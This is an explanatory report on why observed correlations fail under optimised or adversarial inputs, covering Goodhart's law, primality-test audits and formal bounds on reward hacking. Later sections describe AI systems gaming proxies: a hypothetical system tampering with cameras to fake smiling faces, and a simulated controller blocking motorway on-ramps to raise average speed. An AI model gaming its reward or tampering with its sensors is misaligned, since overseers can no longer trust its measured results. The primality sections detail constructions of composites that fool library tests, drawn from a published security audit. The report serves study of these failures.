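# Observed correlations under adversarially chosen inputs

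## What a correlation in past cases does and does not tell us

An observed correlation is a statistical association between two quantities in a sample of typical or past cases. Doctors, lenders and engineers rely on such associations whenever they use something they can measure to judge something they can't measure directly. The association describes the kind of case that was in the sample. It may fail on cases that a person picked or a search procedure found, because a search can find cases that would almost never turn up in an ordinary sample. Economists call one form of this problem Goodhart's law, and researchers in computer security and machine learning study a related form called adversarial attacks.

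A school test illustrates the problem. A French teacher estimates how many of the 2,000 words on the syllabus each pupil has learned by testing twenty words drawn at random. Over the years, the marks correlate well with knowledge, since a pupil who knows 1,800 of the words gets about eighteen right and a pupil who knows 200 gets about two. Then one pupil sees the list the evening before, learns only those twenty words, and gets full marks with 1% of the vocabulary. If he had learned twenty words at random, his chance of full marks would have been about 1 in 4 × 10⁴⁷. The teacher's statistics were sound, but data from past classes, however many, would not have shown her such a pupil.

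### Proxy, target and exception

The mark is the *proxy*, the quantity the teacher can measure. The share of words a pupil knows is the *target*, the quantity the teacher cares about and infers from the mark. Each pupil, together with what he or she has learned, is one input, and the past pupils came from the *reference distribution*, written P. The pupil with the list is an *exception*, an input whose target differs from what the proxy indicates. Inputs that an adversary or optimiser picks, instead of drawing them from P, are *chosen inputs*, and their distribution is written Q. The *search budget* is the number of candidates, queries or computing steps that the adversary or optimiser may use, which for the pupil was one look at a sheet of paper.

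The usual measure of association is the correlation coefficient. For a proxy U and a target V it is

r = cov(U, V) / (s_U × s_V),

where cov(U, V), the covariance, is the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means, and s_U and s_V are their standard deviations. The division keeps r between −1 and 1. Since r rests on averages over P, each kind of input counts in proportion to how often it turns up, and rare exceptions hardly move it. Suppose that proxy and target are both yes-or-no quantities, that each is "yes" half the time, and that they disagree on a share e of inputs, equally often in each direction. Then r = 1 − 2e. With three exceptions in every 10,000 inputs, r is 0.9994, which most people would call a perfect correlation. An adversary who submits only exceptions, some of each direction, produces a sample in which the same two quantities have a correlation of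 −1.

### Who picks the inputs, and when

Whether an observed correlation carries over to new cases depends a good deal on where the new cases come from. Four situations matter here.

| Source of the inputs | When the choice happens | What the choice aims at | In the vocabulary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples from P | At any time, by the same process as before | Nothing | Next year's class at the same school |
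| Natural distribution shift | Without regard to the proxy | Nothing connected with the proxy | A class that used another textbook |
| An optimiser | With the proxy in place to steer the search | A high score, whether or not the target follows | The pupil who learns the leaked words |
| An adversary | After seeing or querying the proxy | The error itself | A critic who coaches a pupil without French to full marks, to discredit the test |

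The observed correlation is direct evidence only about fresh samples from P. A *natural distribution shift* is a change in the inputs, such as new cameras or new hospitals, that nobody chose in order to cause errors. It can still cause them, but it arises without regard to the model or test it affects. The publisher of the other textbook had never seen the teacher's list, and the teacher had drawn her words at random, so the words that the new class missed are no more likely to be on the list than any other words of the syllabus, and the marks still track knowledge. Most proxies involve no such random draw. A program that recognises tumours in scans from one hospital may do worse on another's, for example. How far ordinary accuracy carries over to natural shifts therefore has to be measured, and the comparisons across models below address this.

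An attacker acts after inspecting the model or querying it repeatedly, and this difference in timing also affects repair. When a new textbook has changed the marks, the teacher can test the new class, recalculate the correlation and correct for it, and the class stays the same while she does so. When she replaces a leaked list, a pupil who has access to the new list learns the new twenty words. An adversary can respond to each correction in the same way, so a correlation measured on past attacks is also an observed correlation, with the same weakness.

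An optimiser and an adversary are likely to find different exceptions to the correlation. An adversary will use any exception, including one where the proxy is low and the target is high. An optimiser finds only exceptions that offer a high score, and only if they are easier to reach than high scores that reflect a high target. If learning the whole syllabus were easier than getting hold of the list, a pupil who cared only about marks would learn French. Whether optimisation breaks the correlation therefore also depends on how hard it is to score well without exploiting an exception.

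### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing in 1975 about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Popular versions make a stronger claim. *Goodhart's Law*, a reference page on GreaterWrong from an online community concerned with reasoning and AI, says that a proxy will cease to be a good one once it becomes the target of optimisation. Its example is a Soviet factory that was graded on the number of shoes it made and began making tiny ones, though the page gives no source for the story. Goodhart's "tend" is the safer wording, since some proxies remain useful under selection.

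*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the relation between a proxy and a goal can break down. It starts with a regulator who cannot observe the goal and so accepts only states of the world in which the proxy exceeds some threshold.

- *Regressional*: selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the noise in that score. The best marks in a class go partly to pupils whose words happened to come up, and on a second test those pupils will on average do a little worse.
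- *Extremal*: selection pushes the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low above the speed its makers designed it for, so that beyond this point its readings and the damage done by the wind no longer match as they did.
- *Causal*: the regulator's own intervention changes the link between proxy and goal. Someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills may build so many that they alter the wind.
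- *Adversarial*: another agent, with different goals, brings about the collapse. In a story from colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as doubtful history, the authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

They regard the regressional effect as unavoidable for any inexact proxy. The effect is also mild. Suppose the score is the goal plus noise, and the two are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally. When the score is four units above its average, the goal is on average two units above its own. A higher score therefore still points to a better state, whereas in the extremal case it may point to a worse one.

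In October 2019, Grue_Slinky, a pseudonymous contributor to the AI Alignment Forum, objected that this scheme mixes two kinds of definition. The regressional and extremal variants, and perhaps the causal one, are defined statistically, while the adversarial variant is defined in terms of agents and their goals. Categories defined in such different ways may overlap, and it is hard to show that together they cover every case. The same comment called the adversarial category too broad to be of much use and doubted that the regressional effect belonged under Goodhart's law at all. In a later post, Grue_Slinky largely dropped the complaint about mixed definitions because the phenomenon seems to resist any single formalism. The post kept the doubt about the regressional effect, arguing that a decent but imperfect proxy has not collapsed if it is as good among the highest scores as it was before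 selection.

Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category overlaps with their other three, as they acknowledge. In their account, an adversary does damage by worsening a regressional effect, pushing the system to an extreme, or intervening causally. "Adversarial" therefore describes who is responsible, while the other labels describe the mechanism. This makes the scheme untidy, but the label is still useful because an agent who knows the proxy can pick whichever mechanism is easiest to exploit.

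Their model of such an agent also shows why the order of moves matters. They name it after Campbell's law, the observation that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, the more others will corrupt it. The regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus some other quantity X. The agent sees this metric and then selects on its own metric, which is the agent's goal multiplied by X. For example, a lender accepts applicants with high credit scores, and a broker wants large fees. X is the part of the score unrelated to creditworthiness, and the broker favours applicants for whom fee times X is large. If X averages zero and is independent of the fee, the broker's metric has no correlation with fees across all applicants. Among the applicants the lender accepts, however, X is mostly positive, because a high X helped them over the threshold, so a large product of fee and X does tend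 to mean a large fee. The lender's selection therefore creates a correlation that the full set of past applicants did not show.

### What a clean test record shows

Testing on random inputs is the usual defence against exceptions. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 inputs independently from P and the system fails on none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This chance equals 5% when 10,000 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At any higher failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.03%.

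Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: after n trials without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in a medical journal in 1983. The rule is useful in medicine because a drug can have a side effect that no patient in a trial suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool the results of such studies, recommends the rule for samples of more than thirty. It also advises checking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, which matters for any test because the record leaves out failures that the tester would not have recognised.

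The number of exceptions that a failure rate of 0.03% allows depends on how many inputs there are. If inputs are strings of 100 bits, all equally likely, there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, and a rate of 0.03% leaves room for up to about 3.8 × 10²⁶ exceptions. A billion tests without a failure would only bring that limit down to 3.8 × 10²¹. *Missing data as data* points out that a count of zero is stronger evidence of rarity when the sample is nearly the whole population. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglary, burglaries are at least rare there. But nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of all 100-bit inputs.

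The limit concerns only how common exceptions are under P, and equally rare exceptions can be easy or hard to find. Imagine two systems that each fail on one in 2²⁰ inputs, or about one in a million. The patterned system fails whenever the first twenty bits of the input are all 1. In the scrambled system, a cryptographic function scatters the exceptions over the whole set, so that even someone who has the code knows no quicker way to find one than to try inputs. Either system would pass 10,000 random tests without a failure about 99% of the time, and a tester could not tell from that record which system had been tested.

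An attacker who can read the patterned system's code can write down an exception immediately. One who cannot read it, but sees a score that rises with every 1 among the first twenty bits, needs at most 101 queries. The attacker tests a random string, then flips each of its hundred bits in turn, testing each flip and keeping it if the score rises. Against the scrambled system, the same attacker needs about a million tries on average. In both cases, the failure rate on the inputs finally submitted can be 100%, because the attacker can leave out the failed attempts. A formal bound, derived below, limits how far selection can raise the rate for a given budget.

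A million tries is little work for a computer, so in practice neither system is safe. The difference between them matters when exceptions are rarer. If both systems instead fail on one input in 2⁶⁰, each still has about 1.1 × 10¹² exceptions. Finding one in the scrambled system then takes about 10¹⁸ tries on average. In the patterned system, it still takes at most 101 queries, given a score that rises with every 1 among the first sixty bits.

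## Prime-number tests: random inputs against inputs built to deceive

Encryption software needs prime numbers hundreds of digits long. It finds them by drawing odd numbers of that size at random and running a quick test on each, since proving that a number is prime takes longer. The test result is a proxy for primality, and mathematicians can calculate how reliable it is on random numbers. They can also calculate how reliable it is on the worst number an adversary could submit, which nobody can do for most other correlations.

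### The Fermat test and its exceptions

By a theorem of Pierre de Fermat, a prime n divides aⁿ − a for every whole number a. The Fermat test picks a random a below n, divides aⁿ by n and checks whether the remainder is a. For n = 15 and a = 2, dividing 2¹⁵ = 32,768 by 15 leaves a remainder of 8, so 15 is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers). Every prime passes the test, and so do a few composites, but most of those composites fail when the tester tries a second value of a.

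Some composite numbers n, called Carmichael numbers, pass the Fermat test for every a, meaning that n always divides aⁿ − a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. By Korselt's criterion, a composite n is a Carmichael number exactly when no prime divides it twice and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime p that divides n. The number 561 qualifies because its prime factors are distinct and 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. The factor 11 shows why this condition matters. If 11 does not divide a, then a¹⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by 11, so a⁵⁶⁰ = (a¹⁰)⁵⁶ does too, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If 11 divides a, then a⁵⁶¹ and a both leave remainder 0. The same reasoning works for 3 and 17, so all three primes divide a⁵⁶¹ − a, and therefore their product, 561, does too.

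These exceptions hardly matter for random numbers. A program that applies Korselt's criterion finds 43 Carmichael numbers below one million, compared with 78,498 primes. Over all whole numbers in that range, the correlation between "passes for every a" and "is prime" is 0.9997. Carmichael numbers also become rare much faster than primes as the numbers grow.

Anyone who wants an exception can still build one. If 6k + 1, 12k + 1 and 18k + 1 are all prime, their product meets Korselt's criterion, because the product minus one equals 36k × (36k² + 11k + 1), which is divisible by 6k, 12k and 18k. With k = 1, the product is 7 × 13 × 19 = 1,729. For a product of 1,024 bits, or about 308 digits, the usual estimates of how often primes occur suggest trying something like a million values of k, which a computer can do in minutes. Trial division by small primes, which immediately shows that 561 is composite,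 would not work on a product this large because each factor has about a hundred digits.

### The Miller-Rabin test

The Miller-Rabin test, from the 1970s, detects Carmichael numbers by checking the intermediate steps of a similar calculation. One round on an odd number n works as follows.

1. Write n − 1 as 2ᵉ × d, with d odd.
2. Pick a random number a, the *base*, from 1 to n − 1, and find the remainder of aᵈ on division by n.
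3. If the remainder is 1 or n − 1, n passes the round.
4. Otherwise, square the remainder and reduce it again, up to e − 1 times. If n − 1 appears, n passes.
5. If n − 1 never appears, n is composite.

The test works because, when n is prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only numbers from 1 to n − 1 whose squares leave remainder 1 when divided by n. For n = 561, n − 1 is 2⁴ × 35, so the test with base 2 starts with 2³⁵, which leaves remainder 263. Repeated squaring then gives 166, 67 and 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560 but its square leaves remainder 1, 561 cannot be prime. Only 10 of the 560 possible bases would fail to show this.

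Other composites pass for a larger share of their bases, but Louis Monier and Michael Rabin proved that no odd composite except 9 passes for more than a quarter. If the tester draws t bases independently at random, any odd composite other than 9 therefore passes all t rounds with probability at most (1/4)ᵗ, or 2⁻⁸⁰ for forty rounds. Composites close to the limit are easy to make by multiplying two primes of the form 2x + 1 and 4x + 1, where x is odd. For x = 3 the product is 91, which passes for 18 of its 90 bases, and the share approaches a quarter as x grows.

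Random candidates are far safer than this bound suggests. Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018), in *Prime and Prejudice*, quote a result that Ivan Damgård, Peter Landrock and Carl Pomerance published in 1993. If a random odd number of b bits has passed t rounds, the probability that it is composite is below

b^(3/2) × 2ᵗ × t^(−1/2) × 4^(2 − √(tb)),

for t between 3 and b/9. With b = 1,024 and t = 3, this comes to less than 2⁻⁸⁹, while the worst-case bound for three rounds is only 1/64. The gap arises because most large composites fail for nearly every base, and those that pass for close to a quarter of bases are so rare that a random draw almost never produces one. An adversary can submit nothing else.

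### What the 2018 audit found

Software that draws its own candidates can rely on the average-case figure, but some software receives its primes from elsewhere. In a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, two computers use public numbers, some of which must be prime, to agree on a secret key over an open line. A server or a published standard often supplies these numbers. If a supposed prime is a product of much smaller factors, an eavesdropper may be able to work out the key piece by piece.

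Albrecht and colleagues examined the primality tests in fourteen software libraries and tried to build composites that would pass them. OpenSSL, the most widely used open-source library for encryption, had set its number of test rounds from average-case results. Because long random composites are less likely to pass than short ones, it ran fewer rounds on longer numbers, and only two on numbers of 1,300 bits or more. The documented failure rate was below 2⁻⁸⁰, but a 2,048-bit composite of the form (2x + 1)(4x + 1) passed with probability 1/16. If rejections raise no alarm, an attacker can keep submitting it, and sixteen attempts give a 64% chance of success. OpenSSL's key exchange was still safe from these methods because it requires both p and (p − 1)/2 to be prime, and the researchers could not construct a harmful pair that was likely to pass.

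GNU GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, picked bases with a random-number generator that started from the same state at every call, so the bases depended only on n and anyone with a copy of the library could compute them. If the bases had been secret, a worst-case composite would have passed GMP's recommended minimum of 15 rounds about once in a billion submissions. Because the bases were predictable, the auditors could privately generate candidates of a suitable form, run GMP's own test on them and keep one that passed. The search took 33,885 core-hours, or about 39 hours on the 872 processor cores they used, and produced a 1,024-bit composite that passes 15 rounds every time.

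Several other libraries took their bases from a fixed list of small primes. In 1995, François Arnault had published a method for building composites that pass for every base on such a list. Each base restricts the remainders that the composite's prime factors may leave. The Chinese remainder theorem combines these restrictions into one, and searching the numbers that satisfy it yields suitable primes. The method also works on longer lists, but the composites are larger. JSBN, a JavaScript library, drew its bases at random from the 168 primes below 1,000, and its documentation stated an error probability of at most (1/2)ᵗ. The auditors built a 4,279-bit composite that passes for all 168, so running more rounds would never reveal that it is composite.

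| Library in 2018 | Choice of bases | Documented failure rate | Rate on constructed composites | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | Random, but two rounds from 1,300 bits | Below 2⁻⁸⁰ | 1/16 | At least 64 rounds since version 3.0 |
| GNU GMP | Predictable from n | (1/4)ᵗ | 100% for up to 15 rounds | New test since version 6.2.0 |
| LibTomMath | First t primes | (1/4)ᵗ | 100% | Plan in 2018 to replace the test |
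| WolfSSL | First primes on a list | (1/4)ᵗ | 100% | Pseudorandom bases, announced in 2018 |
| Cryptlib | First t primes | None | 100% | No change by publication |
| JSBN | Random choice from 168 primes | At most (1/2)ᵗ | 100% | No reply to the auditors |

Two of the auditors, Massimo and Paterson (2020), provided the OpenSSL repair. Their paper, *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, proposed a test that has no settings for the programmer to get wrong and errs with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸ on every input. On random odd 1,024-bit numbers, it was 17% faster than OpenSSL's default. According to OpenSSL's *BN_generate_prime*, the manual page for these functions, the library now runs at least 64 rounds, and at least 128 on numbers above 2,048 bits. The same page gives an error rate of 2⁻⁴³⁵ for 1,024-bit primes that OpenSSL generates itself, compared with 2⁻¹²⁸ for a number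 of that size from any source.

In *Fooling primality tests on smartcards*, Sedlacek, Jancar and Svenda (2020) gave nine smartcards composites in place of the required primes. Eight did not check for primality, so the attacks worked even with ordinary composites and recovered the private key. Cards already in use are hard to fix because the relevant code is often in read-only memory.

### Why secret random choices matter

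OpenSSL's two rounds performed exactly as the worst-case bound allows, since (1/4)² = 1/16. The mistake was to apply an average-case figure to numbers from untrusted sources. The bound did not protect GMP or the libraries with fixed lists at all. It covers every composite, but only if the tester draws the bases at random and the adversary cannot predict them when choosing n. An adversary who knows the bases can choose a composite n that passes the test.

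A secret draw protects the tester even when the adversary has read all the code and seen the results of every earlier test. (Randomised smoothing, a method for certifying image classifiers, also relies on the tester's own randomness.) But the bound applies to each submission separately, so the tester has to run enough rounds to allow for repeated attempts. With 64 rounds, the probability that any of a billion attempts succeeds is only about 3 × 10⁻³⁰.

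### Baillie-PSW, a test without a known exception

Baillie-PSW, the test that GMP adopted, combines one Miller-Rabin round, always with base 2, and a Lucas test, which uses sequences similar to the Fibonacci numbers. Every prime p other than 2 and 5 divides the Fibonacci number at position p − 1 or p + 1, depending on the last digit of p. For example, 7 divides the eighth Fibonacci number, 21, and 11 divides the tenth, 55. Some composites pass a Lucas test and others pass Miller-Rabin with base 2, but nobody has found one that passes both parts of Baillie-PSW.

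Nothing in the procedure is secret, so the case for its reliability is based on evidence instead of a proof. Albrecht and colleagues cite a computer check that found no exception below 2⁶⁴. In a message to a GMP mailing list titled *Does the number of reps for mpz_probab_prime_p() really change much?*, Bodrato (2026) gave the same limit but cautioned that it depends on one person's work. Numbers below 2⁶⁴ have at most twenty digits, far fewer than encryption requires. Pomerance has given an informal argument that infinitely many exceptions exist.

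People who know exactly how the test works have tried and failed to construct an exception. Their failure is stronger evidence for the test than any feasible number of random trials, though one new construction could overturn it. Arnault had a method for defeating each half of the test, but the two seem hard to combine. To defeat Miller-Rabin, he chose prime factors p for which p − 1 is a multiple of p₁ − 1, where p₁ is the first factor. To defeat the Lucas test, he needed p + 1 to be a multiple of p₁ + 1.

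The auditors still recommended Baillie-PSW, partly because it takes only about as long as three Miller-Rabin rounds. According to the GMP 6.2.0 release notes, it replaces the first 24 Miller-Rabin rounds in that library, so a programmer who asks for 15 rounds now gets Baillie-PSW alone. No one knows how to build a composite that passes Baillie-PSW, whereas 15 Miller-Rabin rounds with secret bases would let a worst-case composite through about once in a billion attempts. The error rate with secret bases, however, will hold regardless of future discoveries in number theory.

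### A concept formed from random cases

*Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a post by Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, uses the Fermat test to examine a more general problem. In its example, people have seen the test pass on many random numbers and have formed the concept "prime" to explain this. They then use a computer to search for a large number that passes the test and has some other property P. If P is rare among primes but common among composites, the search may return a Carmichael number. For someone attacking a key exchange, P is that the number makes the key easy to recover, as a number with small enough factors does.

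Christiano is concerned about AI systems that choose actions by predicting what sensors will show. In ordinary data, cameras show smiling people because people are happy. Tampering with the cameras could produce the same pictures, so a system searching for actions that lead to good pictures may choose tampering if it is easier than making people happy. More data from untouched cameras would not help distinguish real happiness from tampering, just as testing more random numbers would be very unlikely to turn up a Carmichael number.

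For primes, the Miller-Rabin test does tell the two cases apart. Christiano asks whether some efficient procedure can always distinguish two sufficiently different mechanisms that produce the same result. He knew of no counterexample, but he gave only about a 20% chance that a precise version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The history of primality testing gives some reason for his doubt, since people had the Fermat test long before anyone found a robust one, and he sees no obvious automatic way to get from the first to the second. Still, the analogy establishes a possibility and gives little evidence of how likely it is. Christiano himself calls a system that cannot distinguish real smiles from faked ones an extremely weird situation.

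### When the worst case misleads

Choosing an algorithm by its worst case can also lead to the wrong choice for ordinary work. Linear programming means finding the best value of a linear quantity, such as profit, under linear constraints, such as limits on labour and materials. George Dantzig's simplex method, from the 1940s, moves from corner to corner of the region the constraints allow, improving the result as it goes. It routinely solves problems with millions of variables. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which the number of steps roughly doubles with each added variable, so fifty variables can require about 10¹⁵ steps. The later ellipsoid method has a much better worst-case guarantee but is far slower than simplex in practice.

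Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed an explanation for this, called *smoothed analysis*. An adversary chooses any linear program, and a little random bell-curve noise is then added to its numbers. They proved that, for one version of the simplex method, the expected running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The hard problems are therefore so isolated that small measurement errors usually move an input away from them. A company planning its deliveries has such errors in its data, and nobody is trying to slow its computer down. A website that solves linear programs for strangers is less protected, because a stranger can submit Klee and Minty's numbers exactly.

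People also defend worst-case thinking when there is no opponent. If most options are bad, even a blind choice will probably turn out badly, though it would succeed half the time if half the options were good. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message because a method that withstands this also withstands weaker eavesdroppers, so they don't have to estimate how common eavesdropping is. A planner who faces a hundred unlikely failures may guard against each because it is not unlikely that at least one will happen. In these cases, it is somewhat reasonable to object that a particular failure is far-fetched, but it is much less reasonable when someone is searching for that failure. But a guarantee against every input is often unattainable, particularly in machine learning, so an analyst usually has to specify which parts of the situation an adversary controls and make statistical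 assumptions about the rest.

Whether a primality test faces adversarial input depends mostly on who supplied the number. Botan, another library in the audit, let the programmer state whether a number was random and set its rounds accordingly, which works as long as programmers answer correctly. OpenSSL now applies the minimum number of rounds for adversarial inputs to every number it tests. This adds little computation, because random composites nearly always fail in the first round and only numbers that keep passing go through all 64. In linear programming in the early 1980s, the same caution would have meant giving up the simplex method for the ellipsoid method.

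## Mathematics: what a measured correlation guarantees once inputs are selected

The worst-case bound on the Miller-Rabin test holds for every number anyone might submit, but a correlation of 0.9 between a proxy and a target guarantees much less on its own. A higher average proxy guarantees a higher average target if the chosen inputs stay close enough to the reference distribution, but fairly mild selection is enough to break this guarantee. Extending it requires assumptions about very rare inputs, which are hard to check with ordinary data.

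### The r-correlated proxy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high reward. The reward that designers write down is a proxy for what they want. Designers usually judge a proxy by imagining ordinary behaviour, so the paper measures its correlation with the true reward under a *base policy*, such as the way people normally drive. The situations and actions that the base policy produces form the reference distribution P. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation coefficient with the true reward over P is r, where r > 0. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy.

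Laidlaw and colleagues' definition deliberately allows the proxy and the true reward to differ by any amount on inputs that are rare under P, because real failures occur on such inputs. Average speed, for example, correlates with short journeys under normal driving, but a simulated controller that maximised it learned to block the on-ramps of a motorway. Other approaches are stricter. An earlier definition of an "unhackable" proxy fit only rescaled copies of the true reward, and another approach required that the two never differ by more than a fixed amount. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition also applies outside reinforcement learning, to any proxy, target and P.

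### From a correlation to a guarantee

To see what r guarantees, first put both quantities on a common scale. Let u be the proxy and v the target, each shifted and rescaled so that under P its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Then

v = r × u + √(1 − r²) × w,

where w also has average 0 and standard deviation 1 under P, and has no correlation with u. This assumes nothing about the world. The term r × u is the best straight-line prediction of the target from the proxy, and w is the rescaled remainder.

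The next step is to express averages under Q, the distribution of the chosen inputs, as averages under P. Let L(x) = Q(x)/P(x), the factor by which selection makes input x more common. The average of any quantity under Q equals its average under P with each input weighted by L. Writing E for an average and c for the average of u under Q, we get

E_Q[v] = r × c + √(1 − r²) × E_P[L × w].

Only the last average is unknown. Since w averages zero and has no correlation with u, replacing L by L − 1 − c × u leaves it unchanged. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is never larger in size than the product of the two root mean squares. The root mean square of w is 1. The mean square of L − 1 − c × u is χ² − c², where χ² stands for the average of (L − 1)² under P. The target's average under Q, in standard deviations above its ordinary level, is therefore at least

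r × c − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − c²).

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived this bound differently, by looking for the worst target with the stated correlation. Such a target exists whenever P can produce every input that Q can, and it meets the bound exactly, so improving the bound requires knowing more than r. Laidlaw and colleagues had earlier proved a looser bound, (c − √((1 − r²) × χ²))/r.

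### Two measures of distance from P

The quantity χ² is the *chi-squared divergence* of Q from P. In symbols,

χ²(Q‖P) = Σ P(x) × (Q(x)/P(x) − 1)² = Σ Q(x) × (Q(x)/P(x) − 1).

In words, it is the average, over the chosen inputs, of how many times more common selection has made them, minus one. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, averages the logarithm of the same ratio:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) × ln(Q(x)/P(x)).

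The χ² and KL divergences are both zero when Q equals P, but χ² gives much more weight to inputs that were very rare before selection. An input that becomes a million times more common has a value of about 1,000,000 in the average for χ² and only 13.8 in the average for KL. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing χ² for this reason.

They also insist on comparing the situations that a policy reaches. They prove that limiting changes in its individual decisions generally gives no guarantee, because small changes can add up over a long sequence. For example, when a controller gives a simulated diabetic slightly less insulin each time, the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

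### Keeping the best of n

Best-of-n selection draws n candidates from P and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To find its χ², describe each candidate by the share q of ordinary inputs that score lower. Under P, q is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n independent draws has density n × qⁿ⁻¹, which is therefore the ratio L. The average of L² is n²/(2n − 1), and subtracting 1 gives

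χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

The KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. As n grows, χ² rises roughly as n/2, while the KL divergence rises only logarithmically.

The table applies these formulas to a proxy that follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.9 with the target. The figures are original to this report. The last column also assumes that proxy and target are *jointly normal*, meaning that every weighted sum of the two follows a bell curve. The remainder w is then independent of the proxy, so it still averages zero after selection and the gain is r × c.

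| Candidates n | Average proxy c | χ² | KL divergence | Guaranteed gain in target | Expected gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.26 | 1.40 | 0.78 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 49.25 | 3.62 | −0.60 | 2.26 |

The guaranteed gain peaks at 0.80 standard deviations with eight candidates and falls below zero before the number of candidates reaches 60. The looser bound gives a gain of 0.35 standard deviations instead of 0.45 for two candidates, and 0.71 instead of 0.78 for ten.

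The figure of −0.60 for a hundred candidates comes from one particular target, which rises with the proxy until the proxy is about 1.75 standard deviations above average and then falls. When the proxy is 2.5 standard deviations above average, the target is 0.86 standard deviations below its own average. The correlation over all inputs is still 0.9, because only about one input in 160 scores above 2.5. A tester who could measure the target on 10,000 ordinary inputs would find about 62 that score above 2.5 and would notice the downturn. When selection is weak, checking the highest-scoring cases in an existing sample can therefore rule out much of what the bound allows, but a stronger search reaches scores beyond those in the sample.

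Simple counting limits how often selection can let an exception through. If a share p of inputs under P are exceptions, n independent draws include at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most n × p. A selection rule can return an exception only if the draws include one, so its failure rate cannot exceed this probability. If p is 0.03%, the limit left by 10,000 clean tests, best-of-100 selection can raise the failure rate to 3% at most. This limit covers only selection among draws from P, so it does not apply to an attacker who builds each candidate from earlier results, like the one who flipped bits in the patterned system.

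### A single input of probability 10⁻¹²

Suppose a search always returns the same input x, and P(x) is 10⁻¹². Then χ² is 10¹² − 1. With r = 0.9 and any ordinary proxy score, the bound allows a target about 436,000 standard deviations below average. This is consistent with the correlation because a deviation of that size, squared and multiplied by 10⁻¹², is 0.19, the share of the target's variance that a correlation of 0.9 leaves unexplained.

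A target's range limits how far selection can move its average. A yes-or-no target that is "yes" half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, so no selection can push its average more than one standard deviation down. Targets such as financial loss or deaths have a much wider range.

The bound requires the true correlation r over all of P, which can differ from the correlation measured on a sample. In the worst case just described, the target is an exact straight-line function of the proxy on every input except x, so a tester who drew a million inputs would almost certainly miss x and measure a correlation of 1.

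Where P(x) is zero, the ratio Q(x)/P(x) is undefined and the bound gives no information. Liu and colleagues point out that the target can be arbitrarily bad on such inputs, since they do not affect the correlation. Adversaries can often make such inputs, for example an image that no camera would produce.

### Assumptions about tails

The gap between −0.60 and 2.26 in the table comes entirely from the assumption of joint normality. Several papers examine which weaker assumptions would be enough. They write the proxy as the target plus an error and study the *tail* of each, which is how quickly very large values become rare. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Financial returns are a standard example, while normally distributed quantities are light-tailed.

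El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, keep only the inputs with the highest proxy scores and study how the correlation between proxy and target among those inputs changes as the share kept shrinks towards zero. They call it a weak Goodhart's law when this correlation goes to zero and a strong one when it becomes negative. Most of their results assume that the error is independent of the target.

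If the proxy and the target both follow bell curves, their correlation fades very slowly as selection tightens. A correlation of 0.9 overall becomes 0.54 within the top 1% by proxy score and 0.36 within the top millionth. The target keeps rising, averaging 2.4 standard deviations above its overall mean in the top 1% and 4.5 in the top millionth. A falling correlation among the top candidates is therefore weak evidence of trouble, since it falls here mainly because their proxy scores are nearly equal.

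If the error is exponential and the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1, raising the required score stops improving the selected inputs once that score is above 1. Given that an exponential error exceeds some level, the chance that it exceeds that level by a further 1 is the same at every level. Raising the required score beyond 1 therefore reduces the chances of good and bad inputs by the same factor, so the mix of targets among the selected inputs stays the same. If the error is small, their average target stays close to 1.

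Power-law error is worse because the chance that it exceeds t shrinks only as a fixed power of t. Suppose the required score is 1,000 and the target can contribute at most 1. The error must then supply at least 999, and it is almost as likely to exceed 1,000 as 999, so a good input has hardly any advantage over a bad one. As selection tightens, the average target first rises and then falls back to 0.5, the average for a random pick. This happens in the example that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, even though the overall correlation is above 0.9999. The harm here is the loss of the earlier gains, since the average never drops below its starting point.

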